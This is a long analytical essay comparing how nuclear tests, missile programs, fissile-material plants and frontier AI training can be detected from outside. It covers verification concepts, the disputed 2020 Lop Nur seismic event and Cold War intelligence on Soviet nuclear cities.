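# Observable signatures of nuclear and missile programs compared with frontier AI development

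## What counts as an observable signature

A signature is a physical or documentary trace that lets an outsider detect or identify an activity. An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground, a rocket leaves a hot plume, and a missile on a test flight radios measurements to its engineers. Customs forms and purchase orders also count, since they record what a program bought. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union learned much of what they knew about each other's weapons from such traces, because for most of that period neither side let in the other's inspectors.

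Governments now have a similar interest in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that states may refuse to limit their own AI development unless they can check that rivals are doing the same. Even a government that isn't considering a treaty has reason to watch for signs of AI development, to avoid surprise. But these signs are fainter than those of nuclear and missile programs, and most resemble ordinary business activity, such as a company putting up a large building, filling it with computers and buying a great deal of electricity.

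### Making a bomb, a missile and an AI model

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Baker (2023) writes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that acquiring this material is the hardest step, and that designing and assembling the bomb is relatively simple. Natural uranium contains little of the isotope that a bomb requires, so an enrichment plant concentrates that isotope, usually in centrifuges. Plutonium forms in the fuel of a nuclear reactor, and a reprocessing plant separates it out. Both routes overlap with electricity generation. For example, centrifuges that make reactor fuel can make bomb material once engineers rearrange them. The material goes into a warhead, the explosive package that a missile or aircraft carries, and the state may detonate one as a test.

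Factories build the engines, fuel tanks and guidance systems for long-range missiles, such as intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Engineers fly prototypes over test ranges, where foreign radar can track them. The military then places the finished missiles in underground silos, on large vehicles or aboard submarines.

Developers build frontier AI models using chips designed for the arithmetic such models need. A data center houses thousands of these chips, along with their power supply, cooling and network cables. A training run produces the model: the chips pass enormous quantities of data through it and adjust its internal numbers, called weights or parameters, until its outputs improve. Developers measure the size of a run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the most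 powerful systems of 2024 at about 10²⁵ FLOP.

Analysts often express computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. Each H100, including its share of the server, draws about 1 kilowatt and can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. If 10,000 of them ran at 40% of that rate for 100 days, they would complete about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and draw about 10 megawatts throughout. Such estimates link a calculation that outsiders can't see to power use that they might detect. Baker and colleagues use "large-scale" only for work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months, and they note that frontier development was already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips by early 2025.

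Running a finished model to answer requests is called inference, and the same chips can often be used for both training and inference. Most developers release a model by selling access to it through a website or a programming interface. Some publish the model's parameters, making it an open-weight model that anyone with the hardware can run and test.

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computation. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, which lets a developer use less computation by drawing on the capability produced by someone else's training run.

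| | Nuclear weapon | Long-range missile | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce inputs | Uranium, centrifuges or a reactor | Engines, propellant, guidance systems | AI chips, electric power |
| Main production step | Enrichment or reprocessing | Factory assembly | Training run in a data center |
| Proof that it works | Test explosion | Flight test | Tests on the finished model |
| Entry into use | Warheads on missiles or bombers | Silos, vehicles, submarines | Inference; sometimes published parameters |

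The columns match only loosely. Plutonium in one warhead is unavailable for another, but a developer can use chips to serve customers the same day they finish a training run. A finished model is a file, so its owner can copy it at almost no cost. Testing a model, unlike testing a hydrogen bomb, need not have any effect outside the building.

### Detecting, locating, identifying, measuring

An observer may want to know whether an activity is taking place, where, for what purpose, and how much capability it yields. Evidence that settles one of these questions often leaves the others unanswered.

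In nuclear test monitoring, locating an event and identifying it as a nuclear test are separate problems. Baker describes the International Monitoring System, a network of some 300 stations that detect shock waves in rock, water and air, as well as radioactive particles. Analysts locate an explosion from its seismic waves much as they would locate an earthquake, and they can trace particles roughly to their origin by running a model of the world's winds backwards. Identifying a test was harder, at least in the early days, because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. An on-site inspection could resolve the doubt. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three such inspections a year to support a complete test ban, while the United States wanted seven. The treaty the two sides signed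 later that year did not ban underground tests.

With nuclear facilities, too, determining the purpose was harder than finding the site. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, quote an American official who said in 1967 that intelligence could often locate nuclear facilities, but "what goes on in those facilities is usually impossible to determine without inspection." Nearly sixty years later, Baker and colleagues make the same point about AI, writing that locating a data center is far from enough to determine its use.

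An observer who knew the location and size of a training run would still have to guess how capable the model was. Daley calls training computation a warning indicator rather than capability itself, partly because a model can gain abilities without a new training run by using more computation to reason during inference.

### National technical means, correctness and completeness

National technical means are a state's own remote sensors, such as satellites, seismometers and listening stations, which it uses without the other side's help. The first American-Soviet treaties limiting nuclear arms relied on these sensors alone for verification. They also forbade each side to interfere with the other's sensors or deliberately conceal weapons from them. Such bans rule out, for example, jamming a satellite or putting nets over mobile missiles.

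Writers on AI sometimes use the term loosely. Wasil and colleagues include whistleblowers, customs data and financial intelligence because a state can use them without the suspect's approval. This wider list is useful, but it mixes evidence of different quality. For example, a state controls its own satellites, but the customs records it uses are only as reliable as the declarations they are based on.

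When states cooperate, verification starts from what they declare. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, checks whether a declaration is correct, meaning that known sites do what their owner says, and complete, meaning that it leaves out no relevant site or activity. The IAEA (2013) stated that it has the right and the obligation to verify both. Its glossary (IAEA, 2022) includes a case between the two, undeclared production at a declared site, such as making extra plutonium in a reactor that inspectors already visit.

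The IAEA at first focused on checking that what states declared was correct, rather than that their declarations were complete. After the 1991 Gulf War, it emerged that Iraq had come close to building a bomb while under inspection. Baker recounts that part of the secret program had operated in buildings next to declared ones. States then gave inspectors wider powers to look for hidden facilities, but the IAEA has acknowledged in its Bulletin that it still cannot establish that a state's declaration is complete without a high level of cooperation from that state.

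Baker and colleagues apply the distinction to AI. A verifier would have to confirm that declared training and inference took place as described, that known data centers did no undeclared work, and that no one had a large hidden stock of chips. A cheat would exploit the weakest of these checks, so the strength of the others would hardly matter.

Finding a hidden stock of chips may be the hardest part. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centers, because few companies can make advanced chips and developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many modestly sized sites.

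### Distinguishability and integration

How much an outsider can conclude from a known site depends largely on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies that modern states have armed themselves with and rated each for distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a military or prohibited use from a civilian or permitted one. It depends on the technology's physical features, whether military and civilian development follow separate paths, where and how the owner deploys the technology, and how fast the owner could convert it. Integration is the range and depth of a technology's use within the armed forces and within the civilian economy. Military and civilian integration can differ. Armored vehicles, for example, fill many military roles but few civilian ones.

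When distinguishability is low, an observer has to look more closely. If integration is also high, that closer look is dangerous to the host, because an inspector who comes to check one thing also sees many others.

Missiles in silos are easy to identify, but missiles were once hard to distinguish from space rockets. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964. The Soviet space program used the same boosters and launch facilities as the missile force, so the United States asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, ICBMs sat in hardened silos at isolated sites, while increasingly large space rockets still launched from well-known pads above ground. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this change more to the differences between the rockets than to the cameras used to observe them. In a 1971 estimate, American intelligence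 distinguished missiles from space rockets by their physical differences and diverging development.

Biotechnology is at the other extreme. Some lethal agents are microscopic and also have peaceful uses. Daley gives the example of a fermenter, which may be producing beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. The industry also reaches into so much of the economy that intrusive inspection would expose unrelated trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone" for arms control. The Biological Weapons Convention has no standing verification system, though Daley notes that ordinary politics, including quarrels over export controls, also contributed to that failure.

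A plant that enriches uranium for power stations looks like one that enriches it for bombs, so states needed inspectors to tell them apart. But nuclear technology is separate from most other military and industrial activity, so states could admit inspectors without revealing much else.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to end up in the dead zone. They make this forecast in their conclusion, but it isn't a finding from their data, which exclude components such as microprocessors. It also concerns military applications whose purpose is hidden in software, and frontier training is a narrower category. Daley places frontier training uneasily between silos and biotechnology, because a cluster of thousands of chips is an industrial installation with conspicuous needs, yet the same cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. Daley's placement seems better for work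 on that scale, but Vaynman and Volpe's gloomier forecast probably holds for a small military model that needs only a handful of chips.

### Four questions about a signal

The value of any signature, nuclear or digital, depends on whether the activity must emit it, whether innocent activities also emit it, whether its strength tracks capability, and whether it arrives in time to act on.

Some signals are physically unavoidable, while others result from carelessness. Chips turn practically all their electricity into heat, whereas a company can decline to publish a paper or advertise a job. Even an unavoidable signal can go undetected. Wasil and colleagues suggest that the owner of a secret data center might put it underground or pump its heat into a large body of water. A satellite might then miss the heat.

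Signatures are most often doubtful because they could have an innocent source. In one case that Baker cites, Syria's atomic energy agency bought large quantities of the mineral barite between 2002 and 2006. Syria told the IAEA that the barite was for shielding radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, which is an ordinary use. But the shipping papers listed its purpose as acid filtration, and the Syrian agency halted deliveries after the destruction of a building that the IAEA later judged was very likely a secret reactor. The purchase alone proved little, but the conflicting explanations made it suspicious.

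A larger explosion generally produces a larger seismic signal, but a tester can weaken this link by setting off the bomb inside a big underground cavity, which muffles the shock. In AI, the link between chips and capability weakens even when no one is trying to deceive, because more efficient algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer chips.

Some signals appear only after the work is finished, so timing matters. A test explosion reveals a bomb that has already been built, while an enrichment plant may provide years of warning. Wasil and colleagues want warning before a state gains any meaningful advantage from breaking the rules. A training run that lasts for months could, in principle, be detected early enough. Daley observes that detection provides information but no warning if it comes only after the developer has trained and copied the model.

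### Baker's comparison of 2023

Baker made an early attempt to draw lessons for AI from nuclear verification. The study covers treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet (later Russian) nuclear weapons, and bans on nuclear testing. In each group, the strongest widely used verification system had no known major failure. This record is limited evidence, because few states are known to have tried to cheat against those systems and undetected cheating would not appear in it. Weaker arrangements had missed secret facilities in Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria.

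Baker found that both fields involve equipment with legitimate uses, secrets that the owner wants to protect, and scarce items that an inspector could count. Uranium centrifuges scatter distinctive particles, which inspectors can collect by wiping a surface with a cloth, and AI has no obvious counterpart. But AI inspectors would benefit from a supply chain for advanced chips that is much more concentrated than the one for uranium. Nuclear negotiators had also seen clear demonstrations of the danger, while some of the risks from AI were still speculative in 2023.

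Baker reached a conclusion of "qualified optimism," arguing that certain preparations would reduce the foreseeable problems of verifying rules on very large training runs to a level already managed in nuclear arms control. Engineers would first have to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing the secrets on them, and governments would have to set up a limited system that they could extend later.

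That optimism depends on inspectors having access and on chips that can record their own activity, so it applies much less to a state that has to watch from outside. The later study by Baker and colleagues counts national intelligence, including spies and intercepted communications, among its six main layers of verification. It includes satellite images, on which the first nuclear arms treaties largely depended, only as a less robust supplement.

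## Test explosions: the disputed Lop Nur event of June 2020

A full-size nuclear test is hard to hide. China's ten documented tests between 1990 and 1996 at Lop Nur, its test site in the western desert, had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026). Seismometers thousands of kilometers away can record events of that size. A much smaller explosion may leave only a faint signal at the nearest stations. In February 2026, American officials accused China of secretly testing a nuclear device at Lop Nur on 22 June 2020. The main evidence they made public was a magnitude 2.75 signal recorded at one station in Kazakhstan.

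### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Seismologists first compare two types of wave to tell an explosion from an earthquake. Compressional waves, or P waves, squeeze and stretch the rock along their direction of travel. Shear waves, or S waves, move it from side to side and arrive later. An explosion pushes the rock outward in all directions, which makes strong P waves and comparatively weak S waves. In an earthquake, two masses of rock slide past each other, which generates much more shear. A high ratio of P to S waves is good evidence of an explosion but not proof, since some earthquakes send weak S waves toward a particular station.

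Depth can rule out an explosion, because many earthquakes begin ten kilometers or more underground, far deeper than anyone could place a bomb. Analysts also use the event's location, which they calculate from the differences in when P waves reach different stations. With only one station, they can still estimate the distance from the time between the arrivals of the P and S waves, but the position is much less certain.

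Analysts can compare a new event with seismic recordings of past tests. In *Lop Nor Revisited*, Waldhauser, Schaff and colleagues (2004) precisely located 19 underground explosions that China carried out at the site between 1976 and 1996, 13 in vertical shafts and 6 in horizontal tunnels. A new explosion close to one of these should produce a similar trace, so a computer can search noisy recordings for the old pattern. The comparison can also suggest a natural cause. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (2022) reports that waves from a magnitude 4.8 event near the test site resembled those of earlier local earthquakes more than those of past tests.

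Seismic waves can't show whether an explosion was nuclear or chemical, but radionuclides, the radioactive atoms that a nuclear explosion produces, can. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) lists particles and gases among the signals that monitors look for, and notes that they can escape from underground through fractures in the rock. The United States discovered the first Soviet bomb test in September 1949, when filters on an American aircraft caught radioactive dust over the North Pacific. For underground tests, the most useful traces are radioactive forms of xenon, a gas that hardly reacts with anything on its way up. But a well-sealed test may release none, the xenon decays within days or weeks, and reactors and makers of medical isotopes release it too.

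### The accusation and the replies

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020. He said China had concealed its tests by decoupling, which means muffling an explosion in an underground cavity, and was preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. The speech, which contained no measurements, appears in the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026).

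The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids nuclear explosions of any size. China and the United States have signed but not ratified it. The treaty has not entered into force, but its organization in Vienna already runs the monitoring network. On the day of the speech, CTBTO (2026) stated that the network could detect tests of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more and had detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. It said it had found no event on 22 June 2020 with the characteristics of a nuclear test.

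On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, presented the measurements at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. He said that the Kazakh station had recorded the signal from about 720 kilometers away, and that there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion, as Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports. The same day, CTBTO (2026) reported in a second statement that its network had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 UTC. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and the organization could not assess their cause with confidence from these data alone.

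In *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, Osugi (2026) finds it unclear why the organization first reported nothing consistent with a test and then, eleven days later, gave times and coordinates. Both statements can be true if the first covered only events strong enough to classify.

A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the allegation "completely groundless" and accused Washington of inventing a pretext for resuming its own tests (Liang 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, so the American government had a political use for the claim. China would also have had good reason to deny a real test.

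NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation that monitors for nuclear tests, examined the signal independently. It found P waves that were strong relative to the S waves, as an explosion would produce, but warned that an earthquake can look similar when only one good station records it. Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology and verification, said there was no "really strong conclusive evidence" and that a natural event remained possible (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). Yeaw declined to tell Brumfiel whether the United States had other intelligence.

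Satellite images were also inconclusive. Rodgers and Bermudez, analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compared commercial images of the site's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change (*Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*). They point out that China could have tested elsewhere on the large site, or in the tunnel area without leaving signs visible in the two images.

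### From magnitude to yield

The yield of an explosion is the energy it releases, expressed as a weight of TNT. Seismologists estimate it from magnitude with a formula that they fit to past explosions. For the Soviet Union's main test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, a standard version is

mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

where Y is the yield in kilotons and mb is the body-wave magnitude, which seismologists calculate from the size of the P wave. The scale is logarithmic, so one unit means a tenfold difference in the size of the wave. For a magnitude of 2.75,

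log₁₀ Y = (2.75 − 4.45) / 0.75 ≈ −2.27

and Y is about 0.0054 kilotons, or 5 tonnes. This assumes that the explosive sat tightly in the rock. If a cavity muffled the explosion 70-fold, the true yield would be about 380 tonnes.

The constants depend on the local rock. The Nevada Test Site lies in a geologically more active region whose rock absorbs more of the wave, so the same magnitude there corresponds to a larger explosion. The usual constants for Nevada are 3.92 and 0.81, but neither this pair nor the earlier one comes from Lop Nur.

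| Constants used | Fully coupled | Muffled 20 to 40 times | Muffled 70 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semipalatinsk | 5 tonnes | 110 to 220 tonnes | 380 tonnes |
| Nevada | 36 tonnes | 720 to 1,440 tonnes | 2,500 tonnes |

Seismologists have disagreed about this choice before. After India's underground tests of May 1998, one group applied the Semipalatinsk formula to the seismic records and estimated a yield of 12 kilotons. Sikka (2009), in *On Yields of May 11, 1998 Indian explosions*, argues that the formula does not fit India's site and that the records are compatible with about 60 kilotons.

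The magnitude is another source of error. Press accounts of Yeaw's talk give it as 2.75 without specifying a scale, and the reading came from a station 720 kilometers away, closer than those seismologists normally use to calculate mb. An error of 0.3 units would change the estimated yield by a factor of 2.5. The formula also comes from explosions hundreds or thousands of times larger, so applying it to a few tonnes is an extrapolation.

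Published estimates for the fully coupled case reflect this spread. Osugi gives NORSAR's range as 3 to 15 tonnes, while Dando gave Brumfiel an estimate of perhaps tens of tons. *China’s Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), an analysis by the German foreign-policy institute SWP, gives the State Department's estimate as 10 tons.

The muffling factor is even more uncertain. Liang, citing the National Research Council, reports that the largest recorded reduction is a factor of 70, from a test in a salt dome, and that hard rock would allow only 20 to 40. Rodgers and Bermudez consider Lop Nur geologically suited to muffling because it lies in a salt lake. But Liang notes that China's earlier tests there took place in granite and other rock, so the lower range seems more applicable, at least for the old tunnel area. A seismometer can't distinguish an unmuffled explosion of 5 tonnes from a muffled one of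 200.

### How small a test can the network detect?

Under the Semipalatinsk formula, 500 tonnes corresponds to magnitude 4.2. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) studied more than 5,000 events that the organization's analysts had cataloged in and around the region since 2003. Kitov estimates that the catalog is complete above about magnitude 4.0 but omits many real events below it. That threshold agrees fairly well with the 4.2 figure.

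SWP notes that the network's designers aimed for a threshold of 1 kiloton, twice the 500 tonnes it now achieves. Where seismologists can use recordings of earlier tests as templates, they may be able to detect new tests of a few tons or less, according to a 2020 report that Liang cites. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026) gives 1 ton as an often-cited limit below which the network detects nothing. These figures differ partly because the 500-tonne figure describes what the network can reliably identify as consistent with a nuclear test, while the smaller ones describe what it might detect under good conditions. The network recorded the June 2020 signal, which fell between these levels and was too weak to explain.

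The treaty itself has no lower limit. The United States interprets it as forbidding supercritical tests, which produce a self-sustaining chain reaction. According to *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy*, any test with a yield above a few tens of grams of TNT must have been supercritical. The network's threshold for reliable detection is some ten million times higher. Gamma rays might reveal tests between these two yields, but they don't pass through hundreds of meters of rock, so the instruments would have to be at the test site, with the host country's consent.

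Explosions in this gap can have military value. Liang, again drawing on the National Research Council, writes that tests below 100 tons could help with weapon safety and simple low-yield designs, and that tests between 100 tons and 1 kiloton could help improve more advanced designs. China might gain more from such tests than the United States, since it has carried out only 45 acknowledged tests, compared with more than a thousand by the United States.

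### Evidence for and against a nuclear test

SWP, writing in August 2026, takes the accusation more seriously than NORSAR does, although it too calls the evidence inconclusive. It interprets the 12-second gap as the time between an explosion in a cavity and the cavity's collapse, and places the source beneath the test site. The organization's coordinates for the two events fit this poorly, because they are about 60 kilometers apart and, according to Osugi, more than 100 kilometers from the site. Locations for such faint events can be off by tens of kilometers, so a single source is still possible, but the coordinates don't support placing it under the test tunnels.

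SWP also argues that if China muffled the explosion, its size would suggest a nuclear test. The true yield would then be 200 to 400 tons, more than the chemical explosions in permitted weapons experiments. But the muffling is part of what the United States has to prove. Without muffling, the signal fits a chemical blast of a few tonnes, and mines routinely set off blasts of that size.

Kitov used 76 past events as templates to search the network's recordings from 21 to 23 June 2020 for similar signals and found 30 candidates, 12 of them on the day of the disputed event. Twenty of the 30 fell within the same nine hours of the day, which suggests open-pit mining and other industry. No analyst had reviewed these automatic detections, so some may not be real, but small events are common enough in the region that a faint signal that day would hardly have been unusual.

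Depth is hard to determine from the seismic records, even for a stronger event an hour and twenty minutes later, whose waves were more than ten times larger than those in the American claim. Kitov lists this event at magnitude 3.87 and a depth of zero, and considers it too strong to mistake for the alleged test. Rodgers and Bermudez dismiss what appears to be the same event partly because of its depth, which the US Geological Survey put at 10 kilometers, with a magnitude of 4.1.

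The public evidence therefore supports the claim that a small seismic event, possibly an explosion, occurred somewhere in the wider region of Lop Nur, but it does not show that the event was nuclear. Osugi notes that nobody has announced a detection of radionuclides, and any xenon would have decayed years before the accusation. The American government may have better evidence. UNITED24 Media, citing a *Washington Post* report of 9 March, writes that American intelligence agencies believe China carried out a series of very small tests, but outsiders can't assess that belief without knowing its basis.

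The United States has since tried to improve its detection of muffled tests. On 30 September 2026, it set off chemical explosives with radioactive tracers in a tunnel at its Nevada site to collect data for checking analysts' models, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026).

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the Soviet Union and the United States disagreed over whether to allow three or seven on-site inspections a year, a dispute that arose from the same uncertainty. Negotiators could not say how many inspections were enough until they knew how many earthquakes might be mistaken for tests. *Seismic Source Size and Yield for Nuclear Explosions* traces the early interest in magnitude-yield formulas to this problem. From 1958 onward, negotiators wanted to convert a chosen yield to a magnitude and estimate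 how many earthquakes of at least that magnitude would occur in a given area each year.

Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude. Under the Semipalatinsk formula, reducing the chosen yield tenfold lowers the magnitude by 0.75, so analysts have about 5.6 times as many earthquakes to consider. They can rule out most of them by their depth, location or seismic waves, but some remain doubtful.

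Suppose that 70 doubtful events remained each year and that inspectors chose among them at random. Seven inspections a year would give a one-in-ten chance of a visit after any one secret test, and three would give about one in 23. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious events. For the Soviet government, which regarded inspections as an opening for spies, each additional visit increased the risk. A quota had to balance the risk of missing a test against the risk of spying, and better seismology would have made that balance easier to find.

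The National Research Council reported in 2012 that high-frequency recordings had made analysts at least ten times better at separating explosions from earthquakes. That left fewer than about one problem event a year, so three inspections would have been plenty. But the claim about Lop Nur concerns a much smaller event, and Kitov found a dozen candidates of that size in one region in one day. At lower yields, there are still too many ambiguous events to inspect, as there were in 1963.

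The 1996 treaty provides for formal consultations between the states involved and for on-site inspections at a member's request. Neither is available until the treaty enters into force, which requires nine more of the 44 states it names, including China and the United States, to ratify it.

### Testing an AI model

A country can learn from a nuclear test whether a weapon design works, but its rivals also learn from the test, whether or not the country wants them to. An AI developer can learn whether a model works without informing anyone else, through internal evaluation, in which it gives the model questions and tasks and scores the results.

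Evaluating a model takes little computation. Suppose a developer asks a model 10,000 questions and it writes 10,000 tokens, or pieces of words, in response to each. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for every token performs about 200 billion operations per token, or 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP is 500,000 times larger. Eight H100 chips running at a tenth of their peak rate would finish the evaluation in about seven hours and draw about 8 kilowatts, in a data center that may draw thousands of times as much. Tests in which a model spends hours on a software project take more computation, but they would still look like ordinary inference from outside.

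Nuclear weapons scientists can also test quietly through subcritical experiments, which compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction and release nuclear energy equal to that of about 0.1 milligrams of TNT. The United States has conducted 34 of them since 1992, according to SWP. The experiments show how plutonium behaves but not whether a complete weapon works, and scientists interpret the results with computer models that depend on data from the old full-scale tests. An AI developer can test its complete AI model in secret as often as it likes.

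Engineers can also save intermediate versions of a model during training and test each one, so there may be no single moment that corresponds to a first nuclear test. Outsiders learn the results if the developer publishes or shares them, or if an employee leaks them, and they can run their own tests once the model is on sale. Before then, a foreign government would have to look for signs of the model's production, such as the chips and electricity used to train it.

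## Fissile-material plants: Soviet plutonium and enrichment sites

Before its first nuclear test in August 1949, the Soviet Union spent several years building plants to make plutonium. Larger plants for plutonium and enriched uranium followed, most of them in closed cities in the Urals and Siberia. By the mid-1960s, American intelligence had found the main sites and estimated the electricity use of some quite accurately. But it missed a change in how the Soviet Union enriched uranium, after which electricity use was a much weaker indicator of output.

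### Why the plants are large

In a plutonium reactor, uranium-235 atoms split and release heat and neutrons. Some of the neutrons turn uranium-238 into plutonium, so plutonium and heat increase together. A reactor running on natural uranium makes a little under a gram of plutonium for each megawatt of heat it produces over a day. At 0.9 grams, a 100-megawatt reactor would take about 67 days to make 6 kilograms, roughly the amount in the Nagasaki bomb. The operators have to release the heat, usually into a river or lake, or through cooling towers that give off steam.

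A reprocessing plant then dissolves the used fuel in acid to extract the plutonium, which releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas. Krypton-85 is hard to trap and has a half-life of nearly 11 years, so it has built up in the atmosphere. *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing*, from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, finds that this background would quickly mask the emissions of a small secret plant at an unknown location, so fixed monitoring stations would have to be close together to detect one. The panel considers air samples from random locations more promising.

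Enrichment plants need a lot of energy for a different reason. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, and a bomb needs about 90%. Engineers measure the effort of sorting the two isotopes in separative work units (SWU). If the plant's waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235, one kilogram of 90% material requires about 218 kilograms of natural uranium and leaves 217 kilograms of waste. The work is then

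SWU = V(0.90) + 217 V(0.003) − 218 V(0.0071) ≈ 193

where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)) is a standard function that assigns a value to uranium at each concentration x. A plant with a capacity of one million SWU a year could therefore make about 5 tonnes of bomb material, enough for some 250 warheads at 20 kilograms each.

The first large enrichment plants used gaseous diffusion. Compressors push uranium hexafluoride gas through a barrier with microscopic holes. Molecules containing uranium-235 are slightly lighter, so they pass through a little more easily. One pass barely changes the mixture, so a plant needs thousands of stages and must recompress the gas at each one.

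The American wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was a mile long, covered 44 acres and cost $512 million, according to the Nuclear Museum. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), writes that it employed about 12,000 people at its peak and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. The Institute for Energy and Environmental Research's *Science for Democratic Action* (2005) notes that the government chose Tennessee partly for the Tennessee Valley Authority's power stations.

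### Closed cities and a lake

The Soviet government knew that its plants would be conspicuous. Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* describes ten closed cities that the government built for the nuclear program in dense forests deep inside the country. The cities did not appear on maps, and non-secret documents referred to each by the name of a nearby town and a number. Sarov, where scientists designed warheads, covered 232 square kilometers behind double fences. Restrictions extended to the zone around such a city, where outsiders could not pick mushrooms.

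Six of the ten produced plutonium or enriched uranium. Western intelligence knew them by other names, mostly those of nearby places.

| City today | CIA name | Founded | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novouralsk | Verkh-Neyvinsk | 1946 | Enriched uranium |
| Ozersk | Kyshtym | 1947 | Plutonium |
| Lesnoy | Nizhnyaya Tura | 1947 | Enriched uranium until the late 1950s, then warheads |
| Seversk | Tomsk | 1949 | Both |
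| Zheleznogorsk | Dodonovo | 1950 | Plutonium |
| Zelenogorsk | Zaozerniy | 1956 | Enriched uranium |

Secrecy determined the site of the first plutonium complex. Planners had proposed a remote site near the Ufa River. In November 1945, Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, wrote to Lavrenti Beria, the security chief in charge of it, to argue for a different one. He wrote that the water in the cooling towers would reach about 80°C and inevitably give off large amounts of steam, especially in winter, making the plant harder to conceal. A plant beside a lake would not need towers. Others had objected that enemy pilots could navigate by the lake, but Kurchatov replied that the area had many lakes of similar shape. The complex was built beside Lake Kyzyltash, and Ozersk grew up around it.

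At Zheleznogorsk, the Soviet Union put its reactors inside a mountain. *CIA Debriefed Soviet H-Bomb Eye-Witness in 1957* (Burr 2018) summarizes a CIA report from a source who was there in mid-1957 and described "tremendous heat" rising from the elevator shaft. The heat could not have come from making plutonium, because production there began only in 1958, but the source had also heard that the plant was an atomic installation.

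Tens of thousands of prisoners built the cities, and they were a security risk once freed. Bukharin reports that more than 20,000 were working at Ozersk in late 1947 and more than 27,000 at Zheleznogorsk in 1953. The security service chose prisoners with long sentences and later sent them to remote regions. Removing places from the record was itself detectable. Lowenhaupt, who worked on these sites as a CIA analyst, recalls in *Mission to Birch Woods* that by 1952 every administrative center in one area near Krasnoyarsk had vanished from an official Soviet list.

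### Letters, a tailor and a fur hat

After the Second World War, the Soviet Union took well over a hundred German scientists and technicians into its atomic program. American and British intelligence intercepted their letters home. Lowenhaupt's *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* describes how British analysts used the letters to locate a group that studied the biological effects of radiation. Soviet censors had removed most of the content except descriptions of the weather. The analysts compared about a dozen of these descriptions with weather charts for the same days, and only a stretch of the Urals fitted them all. One letter writer had also described reaching the site by a five-hour train ride and a two-hour bus ride. The analysts then used railway timetables to place the site in the neighborhood of Kyshtym, and returning prisoners later confirmed the location.

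Most of the German scientists returned to East Germany in 1955, and several then defected. They gave a detailed technical description of the diffusion barrier they had helped develop. Western agents had already traced purchases of fine nickel mesh suitable for such barriers, and shipments of calcium for making uranium metal. But the Germans knew the enrichment plant, later identified as Verkh-Neyvinsk, only as "Kefirstadt," after the fermented milk people drank there.

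The evidence at Tomsk was weaker. A German prisoner who had worked there as a tailor reported that 12,000 penal laborers had arrived within eight days in the spring of 1949 to work in a fenced-off area. The tailor's supervisor had said the area was for an atomic plant. In 1956, a CIA officer obtained a fur hat from an ethnic German who had recently lived in Tomsk. The hat's surface had 50 parts per billion of uranium, slightly enriched in uranium-235. The uranium contained no detectable uranium-236, which forms in reactors and nuclear explosions, so it had not come from either. Lowenhaupt concluded that an enrichment plant was probably nearby.

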